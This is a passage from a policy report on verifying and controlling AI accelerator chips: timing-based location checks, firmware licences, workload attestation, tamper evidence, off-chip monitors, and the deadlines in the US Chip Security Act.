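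The last row is a problem for verification. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that Nvidia turns the counters off because an attacker could use them to infer what a protected workload is doing. A development mode leaves them on but removes that protection. A verifier who wanted trustworthy counts from a confidential workload would need Nvidia to write firmware that reads the counters internally and releases only a signed total.

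Nvidia may well be able to add verification features to its existing chips through firmware. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each Nvidia GPU has 10 to 40 small processors for managing the chip. Some of them form the GPU System Processor, which has access to everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers. New firmware on that processor could observe much more than any device outside the GPU. But Petrie warns that public documentation on AI chip security is quite limited, so outsiders can't check how much spare capacity these processors have.

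### How a location check works

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) is the most recent practical guide to location checks. The method relies on landmark servers, which are trusted servers at known places.

1. The chipmaker or a regulator records each chip's public key and the place where the chip should be.
2. A landmark server sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a timer.
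3. The chip signs the number with its device key and sends it back.
4. The server stops the timer and checks the signature against the recorded key.
5. The server converts the delay into a maximum distance. Other landmarks can repeat the test to narrow down the location.

The maximum distance is half the round-trip time multiplied by the speed of the signal:

d = ½ × v × t

Light in a vacuum travels about 300 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 ms, the chip is at most ½ × 300 × 10 = 1,500 km away. Signals in ordinary optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, 200 km per millisecond, so the maximum distance over fibre is about 1,000 km.

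The larger figure is safer to use against a smuggler, who could have a radio link faster than fibre. The chip is usually much closer than either figure, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delay. Signing also takes time. If it took 4 ms, the signal would have had only 6 ms to travel, and the limit would fall to 900 km. But the server can subtract those 4 ms only if the owner can't make the chip sign faster.

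Suppose an exporter declares that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, where there is a landmark server. Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is about 1,900 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 12.7 ms. A 10 ms reply therefore rules out China. A 20 ms reply could come from up to 3,000 km away, a range that includes parts of southern China, or from a chip in Kuala Lumpur on a slow connection.

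A fast reply is therefore good evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow one proves very little because an owner can always add delay. Mulligan (2025) points out in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that a delay might be so long that the chip could be anywhere on Earth, which would itself look suspicious. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, said in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) that the government could separate chips that have very likely not been smuggled from those that deserve an investigation.

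Avellar and Grunewald list several gaps in the check. It can't detect diversion before installation, because a chip can't reply while it is in a crate or a warehouse. An attacker who controls a landmark can falsify its measurements. They also warn that unusually fast private connections could make a distant chip seem close. This attack would work against a verifier that assumes ordinary network speeds, but not against one that uses a limit based on the speed of light.

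The cost is small for a company of Nvidia's size. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate of under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmark servers. The landmark figure matches the 100 to 500 servers at $25,000 each per year that Transformer attributes to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

### Tests of location checks

Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version of the method has worked on Nvidia's H100. According to Transformer, the test used Google Cloud Run, a commercial cloud service, for its landmarks, which suggests that a verifier could rent servers instead of building a network. Neither account says how many chips were tested or how accurate the results were. The test is evidence that the method works on an existing chip, but doesn't show how well it would work across thousands of chips whose owners were trying to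 cheat.

Google may already do something similar on a much larger scale. Two people with direct knowledge of its operations told Reuters that the company tracks the location of its own AI chips, among others, throughout its data centres for security. Google did not respond to Reuters, which did not describe the method. Google owns the buildings and controls the networks, so tracking chips there is easier than checking them in someone else's data centre.

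Two 2026 prototypes try to identify chips without the chipmaker's keys. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) uses tiny manufacturing differences between chips. Its program makes different parts of a GPU race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip. The server also sends a random starting value, or seed, which changes the pattern so an owner can't reuse an old answer.

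Tee and Happel ran the program on 24 rented Nvidia H200 GPUs, with two seeds and ten runs per seed, and used eight of the ten runs to register each chip. A single later run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time. When they took the better match from two runs, accuracy was 100 per cent. But 24 is a small number of chips to tell apart, and they have not yet shown that the fingerprints stay stable as chips age, change temperature or move between sites.

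Timing is a more serious problem, because each run takes about 2.9 seconds, far longer than a signal takes to cross a continent and return. An owner who made the program 1 per cent faster would gain 29 ms, enough to hide the chip up to 4,350 km further away. Registration would also be slow. Checking a chip daily for five years would require about 1,800 seeds, and running each one eight times before sale would take almost 12 hours.

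*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) also combines a physical fingerprint with network timing. It located a B200, a Blackwell chip, to within 79 km and a V100 to within 298 km. The V100 estimate was less precise because the nearest honest landmark was further away. The V100 predates Nvidia's on-die root of trust, so a keyless method might cover old chips that the signed version can't. However, the keyless method has weaker guarantees and works best when the machine's operator cooperates.

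### How a firmware operating licence works

A location check only provides information, whereas an operating licence can stop a chip. In Petrie's design, each licence is a small signed file that names one chip and gives it an allowance of clock cycles. When the chip starts, its firmware looks for an unused licence and checks four things:

- the device number matches the chip;
- the licence number is higher than that of any licence already used;
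- the allowance is reasonable, for example not negative;
- the signature matches the regulator's public key, which is stored in the firmware.

If the licence passes, the chip records the licence number, adds the allowance to a meter and starts work. The meter counts down with each clock cycle. When it reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and the firmware then doesn't need to know what the chip is computing. Limiting clock cycles still roughly limits computation. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, so Petrie's sample licence, which lasts just under six days, allows at most about 5 × 10²⁰. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A training run of that size would need at least 20,000 such licences, enough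 that a regulator could notice the applications.

The hardest part may be keeping a record of which licences a chip has used. If the owner can restore an earlier copy of the chip's memory, they can reuse one licence indefinitely. Petrie suggests recording used licences in spare fuses, since nobody can reset a blown fuse, but thinks a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. At one fuse per licence, 100 fuses would last about 20 months with six-day licences. For the fuses to last five years, each licence would have to cover about 18 days, which would let a smuggled chip run for longer before it stopped.

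Alternatively, the chip could request new permission each time it starts, including a random number so that the owner can't reuse an old reply. This needs a smaller amount of secure memory but makes the system more complicated. A regulator outage could also leave legitimate customers with idle chips.

Petrie offers a design and an analysis of attacks, but no working demonstration. There doesn't seem to be a public test of firmware licensing on a data-centre accelerator. Ansari cites Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to unlock features of a processor they already own, as a commercial example of a similar idea. Intel's system shows that licences can control hardware functions, but its customers have much less reason to attack it than a smuggler would.

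Petrie thinks licensing should be simpler than Nvidia's 2021 limit on cryptocurrency mining, because the firmware doesn't have to recognise a particular workload. But Nvidia would probably want to test a licence check for longer, because a fault could stop a whole data centre, whereas a faulty mining limit slowed down a graphics card.

### What a workload report can establish

A workload report is a signed record of what a chip has done. It can list the code and data the chip used, or the number of operations it performed. The code-and-data version is further developed because it can run on the ordinary processors that manage the accelerators.

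Petrie and Aarne describe a version by EQTY Lab. When a training job starts, the main processor and the GPU use built-in keys to sign a record of the software they have loaded. A temporary key then signs any further code or data. The developer gives detailed logs to an auditor, who compares them with the signatures. If the developer has replaced the real training data in the logs with something harmless, the signature won't match.

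This requires developers to show the auditor a lot of confidential material. Petrie and Aarne suggest automating the checks inside the protected area, so the auditor receives only a certificate. The checking software could block forbidden workloads, scan ordinary code for signs of them, or test a specific claim the developer makes. A certificate might confirm that a run stayed below 10²⁵ operations without revealing the model's design.

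Commercial products already provide some of the pieces. Intel (2026) offers a service that checks a confidential virtual machine and its Nvidia H100 or B200 GPUs together. An auditor could therefore use a verifier other than Nvidia, although the GPU's identity still depends on Nvidia's keys. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) links a confidential workload to a cloud provider's machine. Its prototype compares evidence from an Intel processor with evidence from a separate security component certified by the provider. A workload report could then also identify the data centre, if the auditor trusted the provider.

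Frontier training is harder to cover. Ansari rates workload attestation for governance as needing further research, partly because GPU confidential computing did not yet support several GPUs at once. Rubin now protects a whole rack, so that reason is out of date, but a run on 100,000 GPUs would span nearly 1,400 racks of 72, and someone would have to combine the racks' records and protect the traffic between them.

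NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at start-up, so an auditor has to trust the protected software to keep an accurate record afterwards. Ansari considers the existing performance counters the cheapest way to count operations but the weakest against an adversary, because they were meant for debugging and firmware can access them. They may be good enough for a domestic regulator working with cooperative cloud companies.

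Even a perfect report covers only the work that the developer chooses to report. A chip could spend ten hours a day on an approved workload and the other fourteen on a secret one. Petrie and Aarne propose issuing new operating licences only if there is evidence that the chip has followed the rules. If each licence allowed six days of use, a regulator could ask for records covering all six before issuing the next one. Licensing and reporting together could do much more than either could alone, but only if the chip's owner can't bypass the firmware.

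### Six months or three years

The published time estimates for these functions seem to conflict. They are easier to reconcile when set beside the change each one covers.

| Source | Change | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| IAPS, as reported by Transformer | Use existing keys for location checks | As little as 6 months |
| Avellar and Grunewald | Put location checks into practice | About 1 year |
| Petrie | Firmware licensing | 3 months for a first version, 6 for a robust one, 12 to deploy in the best case |
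| Petrie | Licensing with stronger hardware | 2–4 years |
| Scher and Thiergart | Location checks for international agreements | 2–4 years |
| Critics of the Chip Security Act, as reported by Transformer | Major changes to chip architecture | 2–3 years |

The critics objected to a proposed 180-day US deadline for location verification. Two to three years is a fair estimate for new circuits, but a location check on an H100 may not need new circuits. Petrie, who has worked as a firmware engineer at Intel, argued that Nvidia's documents show the necessary key is already on the chip. "I don't think it would be that much work for them to do," he told Mulligan.

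The critics have a better case if the law requires more than a location report. Mulligan notes that geofencing, which would disable or limit a chip in the wrong place, may need more extensive changes to be secure. Representative Bill Foster, who has designed chips, told Reuters that preventing unlicensed chips from starting would be technically more complex than checking their location. If a bill set one deadline for all these functions, both sides would have reason to think they were right.

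The security of firmware also depends on the chip it runs on. Scher and Thiergart think the H100's rollback protection is probably not secure enough and that new chips may be needed. If they are right, Petrie's licensing firmware could be ready within a year and still fail against a capable opponent.

The short estimates come mostly from researchers who favour these measures and have not seen Nvidia's internal designs, but the estimates look plausible for location checks. Mulligan reports that Nvidia has acknowledged it could develop a system to transmit limited data including location, and Avellar and Grunewald add that the company has since confirmed it is building one based on communication delays. There is no comparable evidence for licensing. According to Transformer, Nvidia has argued publicly against kill switches, so persuading or compelling the company could take longer than writing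 the code.

### Who has to cooperate

Nvidia must sign any change to the GPU's own firmware, including the addition of a built-in location check, an operating licence, or signed totals from the performance counters. Petrie and Aarne point out that several companies make the components around an accelerator, so a network-card maker could add some monitoring without Nvidia's help. The card's firmware would have access to the data passing through the card, but couldn't directly stop the GPU from computing.

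Third parties can build most of the rest. They can run landmark servers, keep a register of chips, check attestation reports and write workload-recording software. They can also develop fingerprints, though registering every chip before sale would be difficult without the chipmaker's help. Petrie would have a regulator make licensing decisions, because a manufacturer might be reluctant to refuse its own customers. The manufacturer could still deliver the licences through its existing servers.

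Nvidia can install new firmware on every chip before it leaves the factory, but chips already sold get it only if their owners accept the update. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of easier access to future exports. Under an international agreement, governments could order owners to install it and use attestation to check that they had.

These incentives would have little effect on someone who already holds smuggled chips. A missing reply to a location check still helps the government identify which chips to look for, but a licence has no effect on a chip that never installs the firmware. Ampere chips lack the on-die root of trust that Nvidia introduced with Hopper, so even a willing owner could not give them the same protection through an update.

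## What existing security blocks cannot assure

A firmware update saves years only if the chip it runs on can stop the owner from faking the results. How hard an owner will try to fake them depends on the agreement, and CNAS distinguishes three settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, owners have little reason to attack their chips. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will cheat if they expect to get away with it. In an openly adversarial setting, they will cheat even if everyone knows.

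To show how much effort to expect, Petrie and Aarne compare a company evading domestic rules to Volkswagen, where dozens of employees worked on modifying cars to cheat emissions tests. A state secretly breaking a treaty might use hundreds of specialists, and one that had openly abandoned it might use thousands.

Willingness to attack a chip is separate from the ability to do it. A smuggler has already broken the law and can open a chip without worrying about leaving marks, but may not have a laboratory. A treaty party may have some of the best laboratories in the world but has to hide what it does with them.

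### When tamper evidence is enough

Ansari argues that treaties need tamper-evident chips and should not wait for chips that are impossible to break into. Against companies and non-state groups, the chips only need to make an attack cost more than obeying the rules. Against states, they only need to ensure that an attack leaves traces inspectors can find by examining chips, cutting samples open or checking chips against a register.

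Simple arithmetic supports this for attacks that a state must repeat on many chips. If it has altered a share p of its chips and inspectors examine n chosen at random, the chance that they pick at least one altered chip is:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If the state has altered 1 per cent of its chips, inspectors who examine 300 have a 95 per cent chance of picking an altered one. That chance is almost the same for a stock of 100,000 chips as for 10 million. This assumes that the state has declared all its chips and that inspectors can recognise an altered one.

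Sampling is nearly useless against an attack that needs only one chip. If the state alters one chip in a million, the same 300 inspections have a 0.03 per cent chance of finding it. The state's engineers could take that chip apart, find a flaw in the firmware, and exploit it on all the others without opening them. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state could use such a flaw across its entire stock.

Tamper evidence also does not stop a state that expels the inspectors and keeps its chips. The other parties would know, but they might have little time to respond. Stopping such a state takes tamper response, and that technology is less mature. Petrie and Aarne count four products with the highest US government rating for tamper-responsive enclosures, all built to protect small cryptographic processors. They think states could probably defeat even the best current enclosures, though the cost per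 device is unknown. An enclosure for an AI accelerator would also have to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat. Ansari's standard is therefore attractive partly because the stricter one may not be achievable in time.

### Gaps in the chips already sold

Existing accelerators may not meet even the lower standard. Ansari quotes a RAND report's warning that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Researchers have published several physical attacks on commercial confidential computing systems. An owner who extracted a chip's key could sign false reports in that chip's name.

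Each chip has its own key, so a state would have to repeat the extraction for every chip it wanted to impersonate, and random inspections should help detect this. But data centres regularly lose chips to ordinary faults. A state could report a chip it destroyed while extracting the key as one of these failures, so inspectors would need to see the failed chips too.

The strength of the existing protection is hard to judge. Security experts told Baker and colleagues that hardware companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. At the time, Nvidia had no bug bounty programme to pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Many of the experts also favoured a part of the chip reserved entirely for security, whereas Nvidia's GPUs use a processor with broader duties. However, Petrie and Aarne cite evidence that Nvidia has formally verified some of its security code, meaning that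 engineers have proved mathematically that it does what they specified. Baker and colleagues also acknowledge that existing features might be secure enough.

A domestic regulator could ask Nvidia about all this and probably believe the answer. A rival state would want to check for itself, and a closed chip makes that difficult. From the measures that Baker and colleagues describe, an audit would involve roughly these steps:

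1. The chipmaker discloses the firmware and the design of the security circuits.
2. Inspectors take randomly chosen chips apart layer by layer, photograph the layers with an electron microscope, and compare them with the design.
3. They confirm that the chip really depends on the security block. A perfectly genuine OpenTitan block could be a decoy, connected to nothing important.
4. They read the start-up firmware directly from the chip's memory, because dishonest firmware could give a false report about itself.
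5. They search the design for flaws and hidden functions.

A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, but laboratories could work on many copies at once, exposing a different layer in each. Getting the chipmaker's consent is probably harder than the laboratory work, since the design is among its most valuable secrets.

Even a cooperative chipmaker belongs to one side or the other. If the United States inspected data centres full of Huawei chips, it would have to consider that the chips might be faster than specified, letting their owners do more computation than they declared. If China accepted verification on Nvidia chips, it would worry about spying and sabotage. Petrie and Aarne point out that sabotage could consist of small, unpredictable errors that slow research, much as the Stuxnet malware secretly disrupted industrial equipment.

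An audit can't settle this permanently, because whoever holds the signing key can change the firmware afterwards. Baker and colleagues suggest revoking the chipmaker's key and having the verifier approve firmware instead. Petrie and Aarne propose that the chip accept an update only if a set number of governments have signed it. Both ideas require a chip that allows the key Nvidia installed to be replaced.

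For export tracking, the government doing the checking trusts the supplier, so closed designs and suspected backdoors matter much less. Firmware could save years there, at least against smugglers who can't extract keys. In a treaty between rivals, firmware on existing chips looks more like a temporary measure that would need seals and inspections.

### What robust on-chip verification requires

Baker and colleagues' two basic hardware requirements are secure boot that nobody can disable without leaving evidence and a private key that the chip's owner can't secretly read or replace. Confidential computing and tamper-proofing would help but aren't essential. The table adds two conditions from their more detailed analysis and sets out what might be possible without a new chip.

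| Requirement | On chips already sold | When it needs new silicon |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot that stays on | An update might remove the option to turn it off, and seals could reveal physical interference | If the flaw is in the circuits or in start-up code that nobody can edit |
| A protected private key | Recent Nvidia GPUs have a key, but its protection against a state is unproven | If the key storage is too weak |
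| An honest design | The maker could disclose it and inspectors could take samples apart | If the maker refuses, or the audit finds a fault in the hardware |
| A complete record of workloads | Firmware could keep a count of its reports, or inspectors could compare chip-hours | If the chip has no secure storage and chip-hours are too imprecise |
| Confidential computing (helpful) | Available on recent Nvidia chips | For chips that lack it |
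| Tamper-proofing on the chip (helpful) | Not available | Always |

The record has to be complete because an owner could hold back reports. Suppose an owner runs 1,000 chips in a data centre for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours, and hands over reports covering 600,000. The owner then has to explain the other 120,000. Inspectors can calculate this gap without trusting the chip's storage, as long as they know how many chips were running and for how long.

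On paper, current chips could meet both basic requirements. But Baker and colleagues expect on-chip mechanisms to have flaws that nobody can repair, unless there is a major effort that might include replacing millions of chips. Auditing an existing chip would test this, and the audit could begin long before anyone agreed on a specification for the next one. If it found only faults that firmware could fix, there would be much less need for new silicon.

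### What new silicon could add

In a firmware licensing scheme, an attacker has to defeat one check on each chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes spreading thousands of checks across the chip. Each small security block works as follows:

1. The block generates a random number and sends it out of the chip.
2. An authority signs a licence for that number and returns it.
3. The block checks the signature and adds to its stored allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on.
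4. The allowance falls by one with each operation.
5. At zero, the block stops doing its own small but necessary job, such as directing data to the right part of the chip.

An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the work they do. Glitching a circuit or editing it with an ion beam might work once, but repeating it thousands of times on every chip would be very hard. The main design also has no secret key to steal, because the blocks just check signatures, using the authority's public key.

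The blocks would take up little of the chip. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks need 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* treats this as a share of the chip's area, although transistor density varies across a chip. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors is tight once designers add protection against glitches and against attackers who measure the chip's power use. Even blocks with five times as many transistors would use only 2.5 per cent of the total. But the blocks have to be simple. By the earlier estimate, a complete Caliptra subsystem has about 6.6 million transistors, so 10,000 copies would use more than four-fifths of the H100's transistors.

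The larger problems are time and adoption. The blocks need a new compute die, and if Nvidia has not yet begun to consider them, the first sales would be in 2029 by the earlier estimate. Somebody would also have to run the licensing service. The paper assumes two licences a day for each block, so a million chips with 10,000 blocks each would need 20 billion licences a day. Computers can handle that, but customers would rely on the service to keep their data centres running.

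A more basic limitation for a treaty is that the blocks don't record what a chip computed, though they do stop it from running for long without permission. A government that wanted to know whether a developer had tested a model before training it further would still need workload reports. The paper also mainly considers a secret billion-dollar project outside any government, and treats a state openly attacking its own chips as a more ambitious case. The blocks would therefore be most useful for making stolen or smuggled chips worthless, and for making it harder for a state to keep using its chips after leaving an agreement.

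### Checking from outside the chip

Attached devices avoid some of these problems because they are separate from the accelerator they check. Both sides can inspect a small, open device without seeing the accelerator's design, and they can replace a flawed one without replacing the accelerator.

Petrie and Aarne think the most promising version is a flexHEG processor on a new network card, where it could see the data that servers exchange. Amazon already fits its own cards to Nvidia's rack systems, which shows that another company can supply this part. Petrie and Aarne's method for counting the operations in a training run gives an idea of what the card could do:

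1. The operator restarts every accelerator to clear its memory, and each card sets its count to zero.
2. Each card counts the operations that its own accelerator performs.
3. When an accelerator sends data, its card attaches a list of all the accelerators that contributed to that data, with a count for each.
4. The receiving card adds any new names to its own list. If a name is already there, it keeps the higher count.

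The list prevents double counting. Suppose one accelerator does 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. A single running total would show 5,000 operations, but the list correctly shows 3,000. Even for a million accelerators, the list would take only about 30 megabytes.

The method has two weak points. The card can't measure operations directly, so it must rely on the accelerator's own counters, its power use or the code sent to it. A cautious verifier could assume that every chip always runs at full speed. A developer might also train a model up to the limit, save it, and bring it back as "data" for a new run. Petrie and Aarne would have auditors examine or delay incoming data. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ in stages would take about two and a half years.

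The card also misses traffic inside a rack, where accelerators communicate over NVLink. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second this way, about nine times what a fast network card carries. This gap matters less for very large training runs, because they need several racks and the traffic between racks passes through the cards. Even if each of the 72 chips in a rack were five times as fast as an H100, one rack would need almost eleven months of continuous running to perform 10²⁵ operations. But a developer could fine-tune a model inside one rack with little traffic passing through the cards.

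A simpler network tap would record samples of traffic for later analysis. It could not keep everything, because at 100 gigabytes a second it would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Baker and colleagues describe the analysis as an unsolved problem. Nobody yet has a reliable way to show from recorded traffic that a cluster ran the declared program and nothing else. If the traffic is encrypted, the owner must also share the keys securely.

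In their other off-chip approach, inspectors would measure power use instead of traffic to estimate how much work the chips had done, then re-run random pieces of the declared work on a separate cluster that both sides had secured. If the results match and the declared work accounts for the total, little computing is left over for a hidden run. The power measurements are imprecise, though, so a small share of the computing could go unnoticed. That share becomes more dangerous as developers learn to train capable models with less computing.

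### How much this weakens the case for on-chip features

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's estimate of a few years for verification in data centres relies on purpose-built hardware of this kind, and nobody has yet demonstrated a complete system. Baker and colleagues also find plausible ways to verify large-scale computing without trusting the accelerators, but the two assessments aren't entirely independent because the Oxford report's lead author commented on their paper.

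If Baker and colleagues are right, an agreement to limit or test large training runs in declared data centres doesn't strictly need on-chip features. Such an agreement would cover much of what negotiators might want from a treaty. On-chip features would still be valuable when the parties refuse to let anyone install equipment, when the rules apply to fairly small amounts of computing, or when the parties want chips to stop working after someone breaks the rules. If inspectors never find a chip, any restrictions on it must already be built into its circuits or into a tamper-proof server that blocks forbidden work, which Baker and colleagues describe as an off-chip alternative. Either one has to be in place before the chip disappears.

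Attached devices might still require changes to future accelerators. For example, Nvidia's confidential computing currently prevents other companies' devices from reading the GPU's memory, and Petrie and Aarne note that this may have to change. A protected way for an approved device to read memory or receive keys would be a much smaller request than a new security processor, and chipmakers could consider it before the device is finished. They might be able to provide some of it in firmware.

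The devices are far from ready. Petrie and Aarne divide the work on a network-card flexHEG into four projects. Their staffing estimates total roughly 50 to 90 person-years, and they estimate that the effort would cost $10 million to $100 million. That is far less than the cost of replacing millions of accelerators, but more than funders have offered. Besides the 2024 flexHEG grants, Baker and colleagues list only an expected $2 million to $10 million, announced in 2025, for hardware mechanisms of all kinds.

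Installation would be a larger job. Nvidia's Blackwell racks have one network card for every GPU, so covering a million GPUs would take a million cards. Using one power sensor per rack would take only about 14,000 sensors, but the measurements would be less precise. Cloud companies would also have to adapt their own systems for managing and encrypting network traffic, which Petrie and Aarne expect to be possible but costly.

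Repairs are another difficulty, because anyone who opens a server has a chance to tamper with it. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions. Some faults can be fixed without opening a server. For the rest, Petrie and Aarne suggest putting spare accelerators in each enclosure so that it can stay shut, or agreeing on procedures for supervised repairs.

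Finally, devices in declared data centres can't find undeclared ones. Baker and colleagues would track random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, and use whistleblowers and intelligence agencies as additional safeguards. Chips sold before tracking began would be the hardest to account for.

The table compares the main routes. Nobody has publicly tested any of them against a state, so the third column is a judgement based on the analysis above. The lead times come from the earlier estimates. The figure for embedded security blocks is the published displacement time plus two to three years for a new compute die.

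| Route | What it could verify or control | Adversary it might withstand | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check in firmware | Roughly how far away a responding chip could be | Smugglers who can't extract its key | 6–12 months |
| Operating licence in firmware | Whether a chip has permission to run | Companies, but probably not states | 3–12 months in the best case |
| Workload reports from existing chips in sealed servers | Which code and data a declared run used | Companies cheating covertly, and perhaps states after a successful audit | Partial versions exist; 2–4 years for automated checks if integration is easy |
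| Power sensors and re-running samples | Whether declared work is real and roughly accounts for the total | States cheating covertly on a large scale in known data centres | A few years |
| FlexHEG on a network card | Operations in a large run and data flows between servers | States cheating covertly, if the card and enclosure pass joint testing | 2–4 years if integration is easy |
| Embedded security blocks | Whether a chip has permission to run | Well-funded non-state groups, and perhaps states attacking openly | About 4.7–6.9 years |
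| FlexHEG built into the accelerator | Detailed claims about code, data and operations | States cheating covertly, and perhaps openly if the chip can disable itself | 3.7–7.9 years |

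## Timetables in law and in Nvidia's own tracking software

Location checks in firmware are among the fastest of these routes, and the US Congress is close to requiring something like them. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI accelerators to have some way to show whether anyone has diverted them to a country such as China. Its deadlines indicate how quickly lawmakers think companies can add this feature. Nvidia resisted tracking requirements but now has its own tracking software, and the software's release dates are further evidence of how quickly this can be done.

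### From 180 days to one year

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House on 15 May 2025. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's page on the bill.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the act's original and revised versions. The revision extended the deadline for basic security mechanisms from 180 days after enactment to a year, and gave the Commerce Department two years instead of one to assess stronger mechanisms. It also changed "shall" to "may" in the provision on requiring a stronger mechanism if the Secretary of Commerce finds one appropriate. Rehman assumes that the chip industry's lobbying explains the longer deadlines, which is plausible, but offers no direct evidence and claims no legal expertise. Because lobbying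 could explain the change from 180 days to a year, the change is weak evidence that engineers needed the extra time.

Huizenga's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered on 28 June as an addition to the House's annual defence bill, keeps the one-year and two-year deadlines but gives Commerce more discretion. The March text required exporters to use security mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable", but the June text requires only what the Secretary recommends in a report to Congress. It also lets Commerce choose whether to set up a system for reporting failed checks, which the March text required.

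The first requirement covers only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law. The June text accepts four kinds:

- periodic audits or inventories at the place where the chips should be;
- periodic statements by an American company, or another that the Secretary considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for;
- location checks that time a chip's replies to a trusted server, using secure software or firmware;
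- any other mechanism that the Secretary thinks can show with significant confidence that nobody has illegally diverted the chip.

Only the third is clearly an on-chip verification feature. *Bipartisan Huizenga Legislation to Curb AI Chip Smuggling Passes Committee*, from the office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, describes the bill as requiring technical security measures from chipmakers, but Commerce could meet the first deadline by having people count chips in data centres.

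The text also says that it does not direct the Secretary to mandate kill switches, geofencing, or location checks that need physical changes to hardware. These clauses limit what the Act itself requires, but they may not ban such mandates outright, because Commerce would keep its other powers under export law.

### The dates beside chip design cycles

The table assumes that the June text becomes law in December 2026 without changes.

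| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce tells Congress which mechanisms it plans to propose | 210 days | July 2027 |
| Commerce publishes draft rules | 270 days | September 2027 |
| Final rule and first requirement | 1 year | December 2027 |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Stronger requirement based on that assessment, if the Secretary wants one | 2 more years | December 2030 |
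| Last of the annual assessments | 5 years | December 2031 |
| Stronger requirement based on the last assessment | 2 more years | December 2033 |

No new chip design could meet the December 2027 deadline because, by the dates inferred earlier, the first Nvidia generation that is clearly still open to new functions goes on sale in 2029. Lawmakers who voted for a one-year deadline were relying on firmware, software and inspections.

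The second stage allows just enough time for new silicon, and only if the design is ready early. On the same inferred schedule, Nvidia would freeze the chips due in August 2030 between August 2028 and February 2029. Commerce's first assessment falls in the middle of that period. If Commerce called in it for a function whose design was already finished, the 2030 chips might include the function and go on sale four months before the December 2030 limit. If the function missed the freeze, it would first go on sale in August 2031, eight months after the limit.

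A function that engineers still had to develop would take longer. If they began in December 2028 and took 16 months, as Caliptra did from announcement to version 1.0, they would finish in April 2030. That would also be too late for the 2031 chips, so the function would reach customers in August 2032. Commerce could hardly require the function for export before any chip had it, so it would probably wait and base the requirement on a later assessment.

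These are the latest dates the text permits. Commerce could finish its assessment early, or decide that no stronger mechanism is worthwhile. Rehman wants the public to press the department to act well before the deadlines, and considers even December 2027 dangerously late for basic mechanisms.

The rules would also miss many chips already abroad, because they apply when somebody exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. An accelerator that stays with the same user might not be covered. If the stock abroad grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, as quarterly additions worldwide have recently, chips exported after December 2027 would make up 60 per cent of that stock a year later.

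A waiver could weaken the requirement further. The Secretary could suspend the requirement after finding that it placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, that it was inconsistent with national security, and that existing export powers had not dealt with the problem of foreign chips outside the rules. If chipmaking spread enough to close Ansari's window, that could therefore also give the Secretary grounds for a waiver.

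### The bill in early December 2026

Congress has not yet passed the Act, and its supporters are trying to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, said that senior senators planned to include the Chip Security Act in a package of changes to the Senate's defence bill, along with two other measures on chips and chipmaking equipment. The full House had passed its own defence bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

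On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three measures in the final defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Politico called this a significant endorsement. People who spoke to the journalist Maggie Eastland said that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed, and that the measures had undergone "minimal changes".

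At the time of that report, the negotiators had not released the final text but expected to do so within days. Until they do, nobody outside the negotiations can confirm that it keeps the deadlines in the June text. Both chambers must still pass the defence bill, and the president must sign it. Eastland points out that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Chip Security Act now has a good chance of becoming law.

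If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, backs all three measures, so a new version would have influential support, but every date in the table would be later.

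The bill has been in Congress for almost 19 months, longer than the year it would give Commerce and the chipmakers to carry out its first requirement.

### Nvidia's change of position

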